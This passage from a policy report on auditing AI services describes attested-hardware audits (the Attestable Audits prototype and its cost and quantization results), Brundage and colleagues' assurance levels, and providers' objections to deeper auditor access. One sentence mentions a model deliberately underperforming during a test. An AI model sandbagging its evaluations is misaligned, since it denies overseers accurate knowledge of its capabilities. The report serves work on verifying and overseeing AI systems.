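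Several frameworks cover related problems. For example, security guides from the non-profits OWASP and MITRE warn about tampered models from suppliers and about attackers who run up a victim's bill by sending huge numbers of requests, but both threats come from someone other than the provider. The AI Act gets only partial credit for service integrity because Article 15 covers the poisoning of pretrained components in high-risk systems, which is also a supply-chain problem.

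A provider could therefore follow all seven standards and still give its customers no way to check the service. A certificate of compliance with one of them is very little evidence that the bill is right. Contract and consumer law still apply to misreporting.

### Attestable audits

Attested hardware could link a safety test to the model that later answers customers. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for cases where the provider won't share its weights and the auditor won't share its test questions. It works as follows:

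1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test software and questions.
2. If the model is too large for the test hardware, a TEE makes a quantized copy and publishes an attestation linking the hash of the original to the hash of the copy.
3. The provider sends encrypted weights to a new TEE, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and publishes the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model and the test.
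4. When a customer uses the model, another TEE compares its weights with the hash in the log and refuses to run if they don't match. Each answer comes with an attestation linking the prompt, the answer, the model and its score.

Keeping the questions secret stops the provider from training the model on them. The customer doesn't need to see the weights or the questions, and can use the attestation later to show a regulator that a model with a good score gave a harmful answer.

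Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are TEEs that run on ordinary processors. They tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, and compared it with the same model outside a TEE and with the 16-bit version on a GPU:

| Measure | 4-bit, in a TEE | 4-bit, ordinary processor | 16-bit, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
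| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports 21.7, which matches the price of the ordinary processor without a TEE. At these speeds, a test that generated 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the TEE and 8 minutes on the GPU.

Most of that overhead comes from running the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expected the overhead to be as low as fivefold on protected GPUs. The newer measurements of confidential GPUs show losses of 1% to 39%, which suggests that it could now be much lower.

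The quantized copy is a bigger problem because the attestation in the second step shows that it came from the original, but not that the two behave alike. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher than the 4-bit copy on general knowledge, so a provider that served the 16-bit model after an audit of the copy would be advertising a somewhat different model's score. Testing the exact model that customers use would avoid this, and protected GPUs make that more practical.

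The score also applies only to the conditions of the test, so the attestation would need to cover the system prompt and reasoning budget as well as the weights. Even then, attestation cannot make a poor benchmark more informative or stop a model from deliberately underperforming during a test.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to trust rather than rely on a single hardware maker (Amazon, in the prototype). But this would increase the risk of a leak, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose the weights or the test questions.

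### The argument over deeper access

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need access to much more than the model, including training processes, governance records and staff. Testing a model would not reveal risks that come from how a company uses it internally or protects it from theft. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

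They propose four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. So even the most thorough audits available now depend partly on the company's honesty.

They also want audits to keep up with changes. Each finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically if one stopped being true. Automated monitoring would check for changes in the API's behaviour or configuration between full audits. This would directly address the mismatch between tested and deployed systems, as long as the auditor could detect the changes.

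Providers object to outside evaluation mainly because it could expose confidential information. METR accepts that developers have good reason to check a report for confidential technical details before publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. A delay is harder to justify if the report finds that customers are getting a different model from the one they pay for, because they lose money until the finding is published.

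Each outsider with access to weights or customer data adds to the risk of a leak. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that evaluators who work inside the company can see more while staying under stronger security controls. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises.

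The third objection is cost. Brundage and colleagues concede that audits will always cost something, and that careful companies could be at a disadvantage if their competitors refuse to take part. Making audits compulsory would remove that disadvantage, but someone would still have to pay for them. If the developers pay, auditors have a reason to please them, as happened in financial auditing before Enron collapsed. Governments could do the audits themselves, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that most of them could hire enough experts or keep up with the technology.

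These objections are weaker against a check that the public gets the same model that was tested. An auditor could replay a random sample of customers' requests on the tested weights, and wouldn't need to interview staff or read training data. This would reveal far less than OpenAI has already agreed to show its embedded evaluators.
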